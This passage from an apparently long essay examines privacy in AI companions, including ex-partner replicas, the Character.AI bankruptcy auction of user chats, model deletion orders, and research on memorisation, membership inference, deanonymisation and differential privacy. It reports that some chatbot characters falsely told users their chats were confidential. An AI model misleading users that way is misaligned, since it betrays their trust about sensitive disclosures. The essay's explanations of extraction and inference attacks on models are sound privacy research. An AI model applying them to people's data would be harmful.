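Daniel's chat with the replica exposes Ines less, because he already knew everything in the log, so it is much easier to defend than Iruda's practice of sending people's messages to strangers. Ines might still object that Daniel can make an imitation of her forgive him, flirt with him or go on arguing after she has left, and the five parameters do not fully capture this objection. Adding use as a sixth parameter would help, since Ines wrote the messages to talk to Daniel and he now uses them to replace her.

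If Daniel shared the files, the exposure would be much greater. Zhou and colleagues list non-consensual simulation and the misuse of private chats among the risks of relationship skills, and recommend that users share these skills publicly only by choice. But Daniel would make that choice, not his former partner, so the problem of getting consent from both people remains.

Wellyanto and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. The lead author had sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive, and the other 2,949 people in it had not explicitly consented to the study. The team removed identifying details, let only the lead author see the raw messages, and destroyed the processed messages at the end. No ethics board requires these precautions of someone making a replica at home.

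They argue that messaging platforms should provide the controls, because a platform can notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. When the lead author requested his records from the dating services Tinder and Hinge as part of their data collection, he met a stricter limit and received only the messages he had sent. An export like that would give Daniel none of Ines's messages to build a replica from. But a tool that reads a local copy of the archive, as create-ex can on a Mac, bypasses any control on the platform's export. OpenAI's August 2026 plugin for searching and sending Apple Messages also works from a local copy.

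### Comfort and dependence

Some users said they felt better after telling a replica things they had never been able to say to the real person, Asia Business Daily reports. Others said the conversations helped them stop idealising their former partners and think about the relationship more objectively. A replica could plausibly do either, as writing an unsent letter can, but these accounts come from people who chose to use one, and no trial has compared them with people who did not.

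Critics worry that users will become dependent on the replica and avoid new relationships, or that using one while seeing someone else amounts to emotional infidelity. Wan Chu, a marriage counsellor in Guangdong, does not consider missing a former partner to be infidelity and thinks that reflecting on past problems could improve a current relationship. But he warns that relying too heavily on a replica could make it harder to form real relationships.

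Some changes users have made to ex.skill seem likely to increase dependence. Shidian Renwuzhi describes people who make the replica wait several minutes before replying, as if the former partner were cooking or in the shower. Others connect it to WeChat, where it appears as an ordinary contact with a small "AI" label, or have it send them something every day. Unlike old messages, which a person can stop rereading by putting the phone away, a replica that writes first can interrupt them at work.

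There is little evidence yet of how often these replicas cause harm. OECD's *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the trend as a hazard because it found no report of actual harm. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, since people cannot report a replica they don't know about. Reading the old messages can also be painful. The lead author of the Personal Imitation Game had to revisit exchanges with former romantic partners, and confidences from friends who had since died, to prepare his archive. He and his colleagues say that anyone offering such a system should warn users about this and support them through it.

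### The legal position in China

A lawyer in Guangdong told the press that using chat logs or online posts without a former partner's consent could violate the law on personal information. But Article 72 of China's Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs. Daniel might rely on this exemption if he kept the replica to himself. The exemption would be much harder to apply if he published the files, and it does not obviously protect a company that processes Ines's messages for him. European law has a similar household exemption. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that it puts private correspondence outside the GDPR but does not give anyone permission to use it.

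China also restricts AI companions to protect the people who use them. A central government policy that took effect in July 2026 bans AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, announced the end of its customised personas. Other large companies closed companion services to comply. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words.

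It is unclear how far such a policy would apply to ex.skill, which users install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. A regulator could put pressure on the model's provider or the sites that host the code, but it cannot remove a replica stored as text files on someone's laptop. People who have lost a companion on a commercial service may therefore turn to tools like this one. The ban also offers no specific protection to the person being copied. If Daniel consulted a replica of Ines once a month and never became dependent on it, the replica would still contain everything the model had inferred about her.

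## Character.AI: users' chats as training data and as property for sale

The companion app Character.AI keeps the messages of all its users, and in late 2026 this archive came up for auction. People use the app to create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to a court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

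Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, trained its models on users' chats. Later, while bankrupt, it tried to sell the chats along with the models.

### What the company tells users about training

Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information, as Jones notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for the court to pause the sale. Training is the default. Only users in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area can opt out, and only for new content, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, a third-party guide to the company's terms.

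*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the privacy policies of six leading American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats unless the user objected. But people told Character.AI's characters things they would be unlikely to type into a tool for drafting emails. Some characters posed as therapists or physicians, and users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company's privacy policy asks users not to include sensitive personal information, according to terms.law, a site that summarises such policies. That request would probably be hard to follow while talking to a therapist character.

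Some characters also falsely assured users that their chats were private. When two American consumer groups tested a therapist character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In the filing that Smalley describes, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, quoted a chatbot calling itself a "safe, confidential space". The company can hardly blame users for believing the answers, because it controlled the model and could have made it answer questions about privacy accurately. It might still succeed in arguing, as a point of contract law, that users know the characters are fictional and that an invented therapist cannot amend a privacy policy.

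### Allegations about children's disclosures

Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI. According to Jones, the suit alleges that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use.

The company's records could largely settle the allegation about consent by showing which accounts belonged to young children and whether a parent had agreed. The allegation of concealment is harder to judge because the company publishes a page about training. Kentucky could reply that a 12-year-old would never find the page, and the date the company first published it would also matter.

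Outsiders know very little about whose chats went into the models. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so no court ruled on her claims. Jones notes that it is still unknown whether the company trained its models on Setzer's chats, or whether they remain in its data.

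In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The change limited what it could collect from them afterwards but did not affect what its models had already learned.

### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company planned to sell its assets at a court-supervised auction. Disney agreed to make a "stalking horse" bid, an opening offer that others can try to beat, of $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. That left the app and its chats for another buyer.

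Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or with the court's approval after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on which data the company may sell and on what terms.

The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of press reports. On 27 October the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, and 39 states and the District of Columbia supported the request. Three days later the judge, Brendan Shannon, declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The court later ordered an appointment, and on 18 November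 the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson. Nguyen reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that Oregon's attorney general presented this as a success for the states. Thomson does not appear to have published findings by early December.

By the time of her appointment, the company had found a bidder for the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware on 13 November, became the stalking-horse bidder the next day, offering to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. Judge Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison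 Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Giella reports that the US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of stalking horse. That choice only settled who would open the bidding, so the withdrawal does not mean that they approved of transferring the chats.

In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms of the sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. They did not withdraw their objection, but the auction went ahead on 1 December.

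The company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, will get the app if that sale falls through. Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December, both sales await approval from Judge Shannon, who will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

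### The states' case and the company's case

The states objected to the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction. The contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The order also had to protect the buyer from liability for users' past interactions with the service. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent, age checks and its treatment of minors, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer promised nothing about privacy after that.

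In October the states set nine conditions for any buyer, including that it honour users' opt-outs, but the company's template contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The Illinois Attorney General explains that the November terms would not have required Smirks and Pangs to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete users' data on request, and would have let it resell the data without telling anyone. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for some users, a risk score the company had assigned. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

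The states' best evidence is a sentence in Character.AI's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They argue that bankruptcy does not free a company from such a promise or from the laws that protect sensitive data.

The company replies that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the service, and that the chats are moving with it so that people can still open their accounts, characters and histories. The sale gives this some support, as it includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, which a data broker would hardly need. However, the November contract required the buyer to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer, while Disney has said it will hire most of the workforce. Smirks and Pangs could recruit its own staff, but so far there is little evidence of who would look after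 users' safety.

Continuity matters to users as well as to the buyer. When Chinese companies closed their companion services in 2026, some users grieved for the partners they had lost, and many of Character.AI's users would presumably be upset to lose theirs. But people who have stopped using the service would gain little from a transfer, so continuity is a much weaker argument for transferring their chats. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide and 21 million accounts in the United States alone, so at least nine million American accounts were probably idle in any given month.

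On 2 December the company also said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a considerable concession to the attorneys general, who had asked for children's chats to be left out, but it may not cover everything they wanted. Their filing refers to users' chats "created when they were minors", and someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 19 and have an adult account. Children who gave a false age at registration would also count as adults unless the company had identified them by other means.

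For adults, the company says that the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the service, but it has not announced a contractual duty to do so. The buyer's owners could change their minds or sell the service, and users would then need a duty that they or a regulator could enforce. Rijo points out that the court could impose such a duty in the order approving the sale.

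Jones wants the court to wait until someone establishes how the company built its models. But at the rate the company was losing money in October, a three-month delay would cost about as much as the buyer is paying in cash. That is a good reason to find the app a new owner quickly, but not a reason to let the new owner use the chats as it likes.

### Why deleting a chat does not undo the training

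Suppose a 15-year-old told a character about her eating disorder, the company fine-tuned a model on her chat, and she then deleted her account. Removing the chat from the company's database would not undo the small changes that training on it had made to the model's weights.

Her chat might also influence later versions. If the company continued training from the April model, the next version would start with weights that her chat had helped to set. If it trained a new model on the old model's replies, the new one could learn some of what the old one had learned. A reward model trained on her reactions, like those that Meta and Chai use, would also carry her influence, although Character.AI's published disclosures are not detailed enough to show whether it uses one.

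The promise about minors' accounts therefore covers less than it seems to. The company would keep those chats out of the sale, but the sale includes the AI models, and any model trained on those chats would go to Smirks and Pangs. The deletion that Crisis Text Line requested from Loris left a similar gap.

Jones gives two reasons why this matters. Models can retain personal information that somebody could recover, so deleting the conversations would not prove that the model no longer held them. Even if nobody could recover a word, the company would still have improved its product with data it may have had no right to use. A filter on the model's output might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

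### How model deletion orders work

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy an entire model, which avoids the difficulty of removing one person's influence from its weights. The regulator identifies a category of data that the company obtained or used unlawfully, and the company must destroy that data and any models or algorithms it built from it. This requires knowing that the company used the data, but not which conversations changed which weights.

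The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, has issued several of these orders. Jones describes two that the attorneys general cited in the bankruptcy case. One required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy the models and algorithms it had built from biometric information collected through the app. The other, in 2022, required WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, its weight-loss programme for children, to destroy specified data about children and any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13.

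Such an order is severe, but it need not put a developer out of business. A company that kept a copy of its model from before it used the affected data can retrain that copy on data it may lawfully use. The expense of retraining is part of the deterrent. If the FTC had only made Everalbum delete its users' biometric data, the company would have kept the technology it had built with that data.

Both companies settled with the FTC, so the orders don't show whether a court would impose the same remedy on a company that fought it. The orders also concern narrower products than a general chatbot. A large language model learns most of what it can do from text other than users' chats, so a developer could argue that destroying the whole model because of a small share of its training data would be disproportionate.

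In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, issued an opinion that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a regulator must be satisfied that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from it, or obtaining the data by asking it questions, is insignificant. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the opinion says a regulator can order proportionate remedies, including deletion of the model.

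Under the opinion, a company that uses a model someone else developed should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, failing to check can count against the company. But if the model is truly anonymous, the opinion treats later use of it as lawful even when the original training was not.

The American orders, by contrast, did not depend on whether anyone could extract the data. If Character.AI's models had learned from a child's unlawfully collected chats without memorising any of them, the reasoning behind the Kurbo order would still apply. A European regulator would have much less reason to stop a buyer from using the models. Jones wants European authorities to examine any part of the transfer that involves data covered by EU law.

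### What an order would have to establish here

To have Character.AI's models destroyed, a regulator would first have to prove that the company broke the law in collecting or using particular chats. The federal rule requiring parental consent covers children under 13 and applies to services aimed at children and to operators who know that a user is a child. According to terms.law, Character.AI's policy says the service is not designed for children under 13. The regulator would therefore have to show that the service was aimed at them in practice, or that the company knew they were using it.

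It is unclear how many of the 2.1 million minors' accounts belong to children that young. For teenagers and adults, a regulator would need another argument, such as deception. A character's promise of confidentiality might support a deception claim, as might proof of the concealment that Kentucky alleges. But the published page about training would help the company, at least for chats after the page appeared.

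Next, the regulator would have to connect those chats to particular models, which may be easier than usual. Jones writes that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had records showing, "in material respects", where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. If the records are good, they could show which models used children's chats. That would protect the company from an overly broad order, but also expose it to a justified one. An ombudsman or an independent technical expert could check the records before the sale closed.

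The order would also have to apply to whoever held the models. The company is seeking to sell its assets free of claims and other interests "to the fullest extent" that bankruptcy law allows. A buyer might argue that a sale on those terms freed it from responsibility for how the previous owner had trained the models. A regulator could reply that continuing to use an unlawfully trained model was a new wrong, and it is uncertain who would win. Disney's licence excludes the app and chat histories, but if the licensed technology includes trained models, destroying Smirks and Pangs' copies would leave Disney's intact.

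The states have asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. He could do that without settling all of these questions, on the ground that the models' legal status is too uncertain. But the models would then stay with the bankrupt company, and somebody would still have to decide whether to destroy them.

### The sale and the five parameters

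The sale is a useful test of contextual integrity because it leaves the text of the conversations unchanged, whereas in most of the earlier cases the type of information or its audience changed much more obviously.

| Parameter | Chat with a character | Sale of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | Character Technologies, passing on what the user wrote |
| Recipient | Character Technologies, as operator | Smirks and Pangs, as the new operator |
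| Subject | The user and anyone the user describes | The same people |
| Type of information | Messages, with account data and risk scores | The same |
| Transmission principle | Under a privacy policy that promised not to sell personal information | By a contract and a court order, without fresh consent |

The sender changes only because the old owner hands over the archive. The changes that matter are in the recipient and the conditions. The company can reasonably argue that the new owner would take over exactly the same role as the old one. When a doctor retires, the patients' records often go to whoever takes over the practice, and few patients regard this as a betrayal.

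But the new doctor owes the patients the same confidentiality as the old one. Under the November contract, Smirks and Pangs would have acquired the records without that duty, so the transmission principle would have changed even if the recipient's role had not. The company's promise not to sell users' chats would have protected them only while the company was solvent. If the judge made the buyer keep to the old policy, honour deletion requests and accept limits on resale, the flow would be much closer to the one users had accepted.

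The case also strengthens the argument for adding use as a sixth parameter. Smirks and Pangs would obtain the data by buying the business that holds it, the situation that helped persuade Nissenbaum. Little changes if it uses old chats only to let people resume their conversations, but the same transfer becomes much harder to defend if it sells them to advertisers or uses them to train a new model for another product. The company's statement that this is not a sale to a data buyer is a claim about use, and only a restriction on use would guarantee that it stays true.

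In the second stage of the test, creditors benefit from a higher sale price and active users may keep their companions, while the risk falls mainly on the people whose chats are sold. As in the earlier cases, the practice could also make people confide less. Some critics of companion apps might welcome that, but selling the chats would still be unfair to people who had already confided in a companion.

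A less intrusive sale was possible. The new owner could take the software and ask each adult, at the next login, whether to transfer their chats, and the company could delete the chats of anyone who did not answer within a few months. Smirks and Pangs would get fewer records and probably pay less, but active users could keep their histories. This would still not solve the two-party problem, because someone who had told a character about a partner's affair could transfer the conversation without anyone asking the partner.

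## What a fine-tuned model remembers

The Character.AI sale includes the company's models but not the accounts of users under 18. How much this matters to those users depends partly on what a model retains from its training conversations. Iruda could send people's private messages to strangers without having memorised them, because it picked its replies from a database. A model that composes its own replies can leak only what its weights have retained. Most experiments on what models retain used emails, medical records or customer enquiries, not couples' messages, so applying their results to companion models takes some extrapolation.

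### Repeating, detecting and disclosing

Suppose a company fine-tunes a companion on a collection that includes Ines's late-night message to Daniel. The most obvious danger is verbatim reproduction, where the model outputs her sentences to someone else.

The model can also reveal private information about Ines without repeating her messages. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text from its training set than to similar text it has never processed, so a tester can estimate whether a particular message was in the set. Researchers call this membership inference. The fact that a message was in the set can itself be sensitive. If the company had trained only on chats uploaded to an app like Science of Love, anyone who detected Ines's messages would learn that she or her partner had doubts about the other.

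Membership inference often fails on models pretrained on web-scale data, but *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable, because developers train them on far smaller datasets, often several times over. The tester may not need the original messages. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to use other samples of a person's writing to infer that their data were used in fine-tuning, by comparing the model with a similar one that was not trained on that person's data. A former partner has plenty of such samples, and so does Ines. She could use the test as evidence that a company had taken her messages, though she would have to allow for false alarms.

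A model might also disclose facts in new words, for example by telling a stranger that Daniel's partner has a father who drinks. A model that has memorised text verbatim can't necessarily do this. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chats between people playing assigned characters into models' training data. The models memorised the chats but assigned little probability to the descriptions of the characters, and even less as they memorised the chats more strongly. A model that can recite Ines's message may therefore be unable to answer a question about her family.

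Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, found more disclosure in a booking assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 8,438 conversations about restaurants, hotels and trains. At each turn, the assistant writes a structured summary of what the user wants. The team had it produce summaries without a conversation and kept the 100 that seemed most likely to come from the training data. At best, 26% of the full summaries and 67% of the individual details were in the training data. Many of these details, such as a popular restaurant, identify nobody. But when the assistant was given part of a real summary, it completed the rest correctly more than 70% of the time in the best case. A companion trained to keep notes on its users might disclose facts in the same way.

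Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at protecting information it receives during use. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. The models became significantly worse at judging what they should share, while fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the control, did not have this effect. Removing every secret from the training conversations would not prevent this, because the problem is not memorisation.

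### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard test for memorisation in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The tester plants an invented secret in the training data, trains the model, and then ranks every possible value of the secret by the probability the model gives it. If there are *N* possible values and the real one has rank *r*, then

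exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values. If the model gives the planted number the highest probability, the number's rank is 1 and its exposure is log₂(10⁸) − log₂(1), or about 26.6 bits. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 16.6 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the number, the number's rank is random and its exposure is below 1 bit about half the time. Someone guessing in the order of the model's ranking would need half as many guesses for each extra bit of exposure.

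A model may never output a secret, even one with high exposure. An account number can rank above all the others while the model is still far more likely to output something else. Researchers therefore often report exposure together with the share of secrets that the model produced.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted four-digit codes in training data. The maximum exposure for such a code is about 13.3 bits. In one experiment they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite emails. Codes that appeared eight times in training had a median exposure of about 4, while codes that appeared 16 times reached the maximum, and the model often reproduced them exactly. For codes that appeared eight times, median exposure was higher when the appearances came near the end of training (6.80) than near the start (3.26).

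A secret's exposure also depended on the other secrets in the data. In a larger model fine-tuned on bank customers' queries, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times. When other codes appeared more often, the median for codes that appeared four times rose to the maximum. So a developer who tests one person's secret and finds it safe cannot assume it will stay safe after the model is trained on the next batch of users' chats.

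Memorisation depended most on whether the customer's query contained the code. When it did, the model learned to copy the code from the query, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When it did not, the model had to store the code to produce the right answer, and exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

This is discouraging for companion models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to write Ines's side of her chats. Daniel asks how her day was, and she replies that her father has lost his job. The model could not work that out from Daniel's question, so training on her reply makes it more likely to store the fact. Much of an intimate conversation is people telling each other things the other could not have known. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test such conversations, but these replies are more like the bank queries without the code than those with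 it.

### Repetition, extra passes and rare details

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used emails from Enron, the American energy company, to measure how repetition affects memorisation. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained phone numbers, which they repeated up to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and checked whether it continued with the right digits.

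| Share of numbers recovered | 1 appearance | 2 appearances | 3 appearances | 5 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

These rates apply when the person asking already has the rest of the email. A former partner might have it, but a stranger usually would not. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of them before fine-tuning.

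Training on the data several times has a similar effect to repeating each message. Developers normally stop training when the model no longer improves on held-back text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that memorisation kept rising after that point, until training had lasted roughly ten times as long. It was also greater with smaller datasets and higher learning rates, which make each example change the weights more. Stopping at the right time prevented much of the memorisation but helped least with rare details.

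In one experiment, researchers trained models to extract information from invented job applications. In 1% of the 2,000 examples, the correct answer was the applicant's favourite number, a random number that appeared nowhere in the application. The models memorised these 20 numbers much more strongly than when they trained on the 20 examples alone. Because the models were still improving on the other 99%, training continued, and each extra pass exposed them to the numbers again. A couple's chat may similarly contain thousands of messages about dinner and a handful about an affair. The developer would decide when to stop training mainly by how well the model handled the messages about dinner, which could mean more passes over the ones about the affair.

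Splitting a conversation into training examples can add unnoticed repetition. Zhang and colleagues point out that each of the booking assistant's summaries includes what the user said earlier. If a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the first of ten turns, that detail normally appears in all ten training examples. They suggest training on whole dialogues instead.

Memorisation is harder to predict in real records than in these controlled tests. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers recovered it. Names in document headers, for example, were very common, but the models memorised them only at a much higher learning rate. Repeating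 a given secret puts it at greater risk, but a developer cannot identify the secrets most at risk by counting repetitions alone.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trained several versions of a chatbot on doctor-patient conversations in which 25 secrets had been planted. None of the models revealed any of the secrets, including one trained for 20 passes over the data without privacy protection. This is reassuring, but 25 is a small number. If the true recovery rate were 10%, a test of that size would still find nothing about 7% of the time.

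### Removing names and duplicates

Removing names is the most common protection, and Scatter Lab and Crisis Text Line both relied on it. But the remaining details can identify someone when combined. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 of the interviews with scientists and used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six to specific published works.

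Later attempts had more modest results. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent proposed identities for 11 of the 125 scientists, but two of the interviews partly contradicted the proposed person's academic profile. The first pass in *AgentDoxx* (2026) produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of all 1,250 interviews, or 9.9%. These candidates are not confirmed identifications, and repeated searches can return different people. Still, the low overall rate may not reassure someone whose interview is among the 124.

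Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish their work. But *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports identifying specific individuals from redacted conversations between people and AI systems. In a separate test on Netflix film ratings, the researchers' agents identified 79.2% of people from very little information, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

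A couple's shared history is especially hard to anonymise. Suppose that one couple in 5,000 met on a language course in Lisbon, one in 20 has a parent who drinks heavily, and one in 1,000 has a dog named after a goalkeeper. If these facts are independent, only one couple in 100 million fits all three, though none of the facts contains a name. Both partners mention such facts repeatedly, so deleting the dog from Ines's message leaves it in Daniel's reply. Friends could recognise the couple from these details even if a web search found nothing, and anyone who recognises one partner also identifies the other.

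A developer could also delete mentions of the dog, the course and the father. None of these re-identification studies measured how such editing affects a chatbot, but it would presumably make the chatbot sound less intimate, since much of that intimacy comes from shared references. A persona file, by contrast, can omit the names and still keep most of what makes someone recognisable.

Removing duplicates takes fewer resources and does help. In Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment, reducing five copies of a phone number to one would roughly halve the recovery rate, but a third or more of the numbers would still be recoverable. Software that looks for duplicate text would also miss a secret that Ines had told in five different ways.

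Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that after researchers removed some people's email addresses from the training data and retrained the model, they could extract other people's addresses that had seemed safe. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) removed the most vulnerable examples from a dataset, but privacy improved only twofold instead of the expected 15-fold because other examples became vulnerable. A company that honours Ines's deletion request would therefore need to check again whether the retrained model exposes anyone else's data.

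### Differential privacy and the protected unit

Differential privacy protects records without requiring the developer to find the sensitive details in them. During training, the developer limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise. As before, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the common version of the formula, which adds a small term δ, often set at 0.00001, to allow for cases in which the limit fails.

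The guarantee depends heavily on the protected unit, which is what the developer counts as one record. Suppose a company announces a strict-sounding ε = 1 for its companion, with a single message as the unit. If Ines wrote 500 messages, removing her from the data means removing all 500, and the general rule multiplies ε by that number. Her own guarantee could therefore be as weak as ε = 500. The corresponding factor, e^500, has 218 digits, and because no probability can exceed 1, a guarantee that weak is worthless to her. Tighter calculations exist for particular training methods, and the model might leak much less than the limit permits, but she could not tell this from the company's announcement.

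Protecting each message separately is also unfair, because the people who confide most get the weakest guarantee. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used for training, half of the senders had written at most two emails, but one had written 5,049. Companion apps probably have a similar imbalance, and their heaviest users may be the most attached to the companion.

A developer can instead make the person the unit, so that everyone gets the same ε however much they write. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, warns that if each email belongs only to its sender, a person's secrets may remain unprotected in emails that other people wrote. If Daniel replies to Ines about her father, his reply counts as his data, and the guarantee for Ines does not cover it. For couples, the developer should treat all the messages between them as one unit, although this would leave out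 any messages Daniel may have sent to a friend about her father. The guide notes that very large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

Chua and colleagues measured how much protecting whole senders worsened the predictions of GPT-2, a small and now very old model. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 19.5 without differential privacy to about 28 at ε = 8 and about 34 at ε = 1. The increase may be smaller for newer models.

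Bhujel's medical chatbot gives a better idea of how differential privacy affects performance in dialogue. Fine-tuning without protection reduced perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, while fine-tuning with differential privacy reduced it only to between 24.3 and 25.3, losing between a quarter and a third of the improvement. Differential privacy did not lower the scores that three language models gave the replies. The version with ε = 7 scored 2.14 for empathy and 2.36 for helpfulness, compared with 2.04 and 2.32 for the unprotected version. A further version, which also learned from preferences between replies, scored 2.41 and 2.62, but Bhujel did not have the three models grade an unprotected version with the same extra training.

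The chatbot's medical judgement suffered more. On research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, the unprotected version got 64% right and the protected ones got between 53% and 55%, about the same as the model before fine-tuning. When the correct answer was no, the protected versions with no preference training were right at most 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the unprotected one. The original model had answered yes to almost everything, and the noise seems to have prevented fine-tuning from correcting this. A companion could sound sympathetic but fail to learn when to disagree, although nobody tested that here.

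Bhujel's results also cannot show how much leakage differential privacy prevented, because the unprotected models had no detectable leakage. Differential privacy was applied per training example, not per patient. On student essays and clinical cases, where ordinary fine-tuning did leak, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only by giving up most of the gains from fine-tuning.

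### Training a model not to remember

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method, called TRAP. The developer splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. The main model then trains on the other half and is penalised whenever it assigns a word a much higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn how people usually comfort each other, so learning this incurs little penalty. But if the main model trains on Ines's account number, the reference model has not, so the penalty discourages memorising it. In the test with the 20 favourite numbers, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of performance.

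TRAP has no mathematical guarantee, and the team did not test it against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. It also has its own version of the two-party problem. If the developer put Ines's messages in one half and Daniel's in the other, both models could learn the couple's shared secrets and the penalty would not apply, so the developer would have to keep their messages in the same half.

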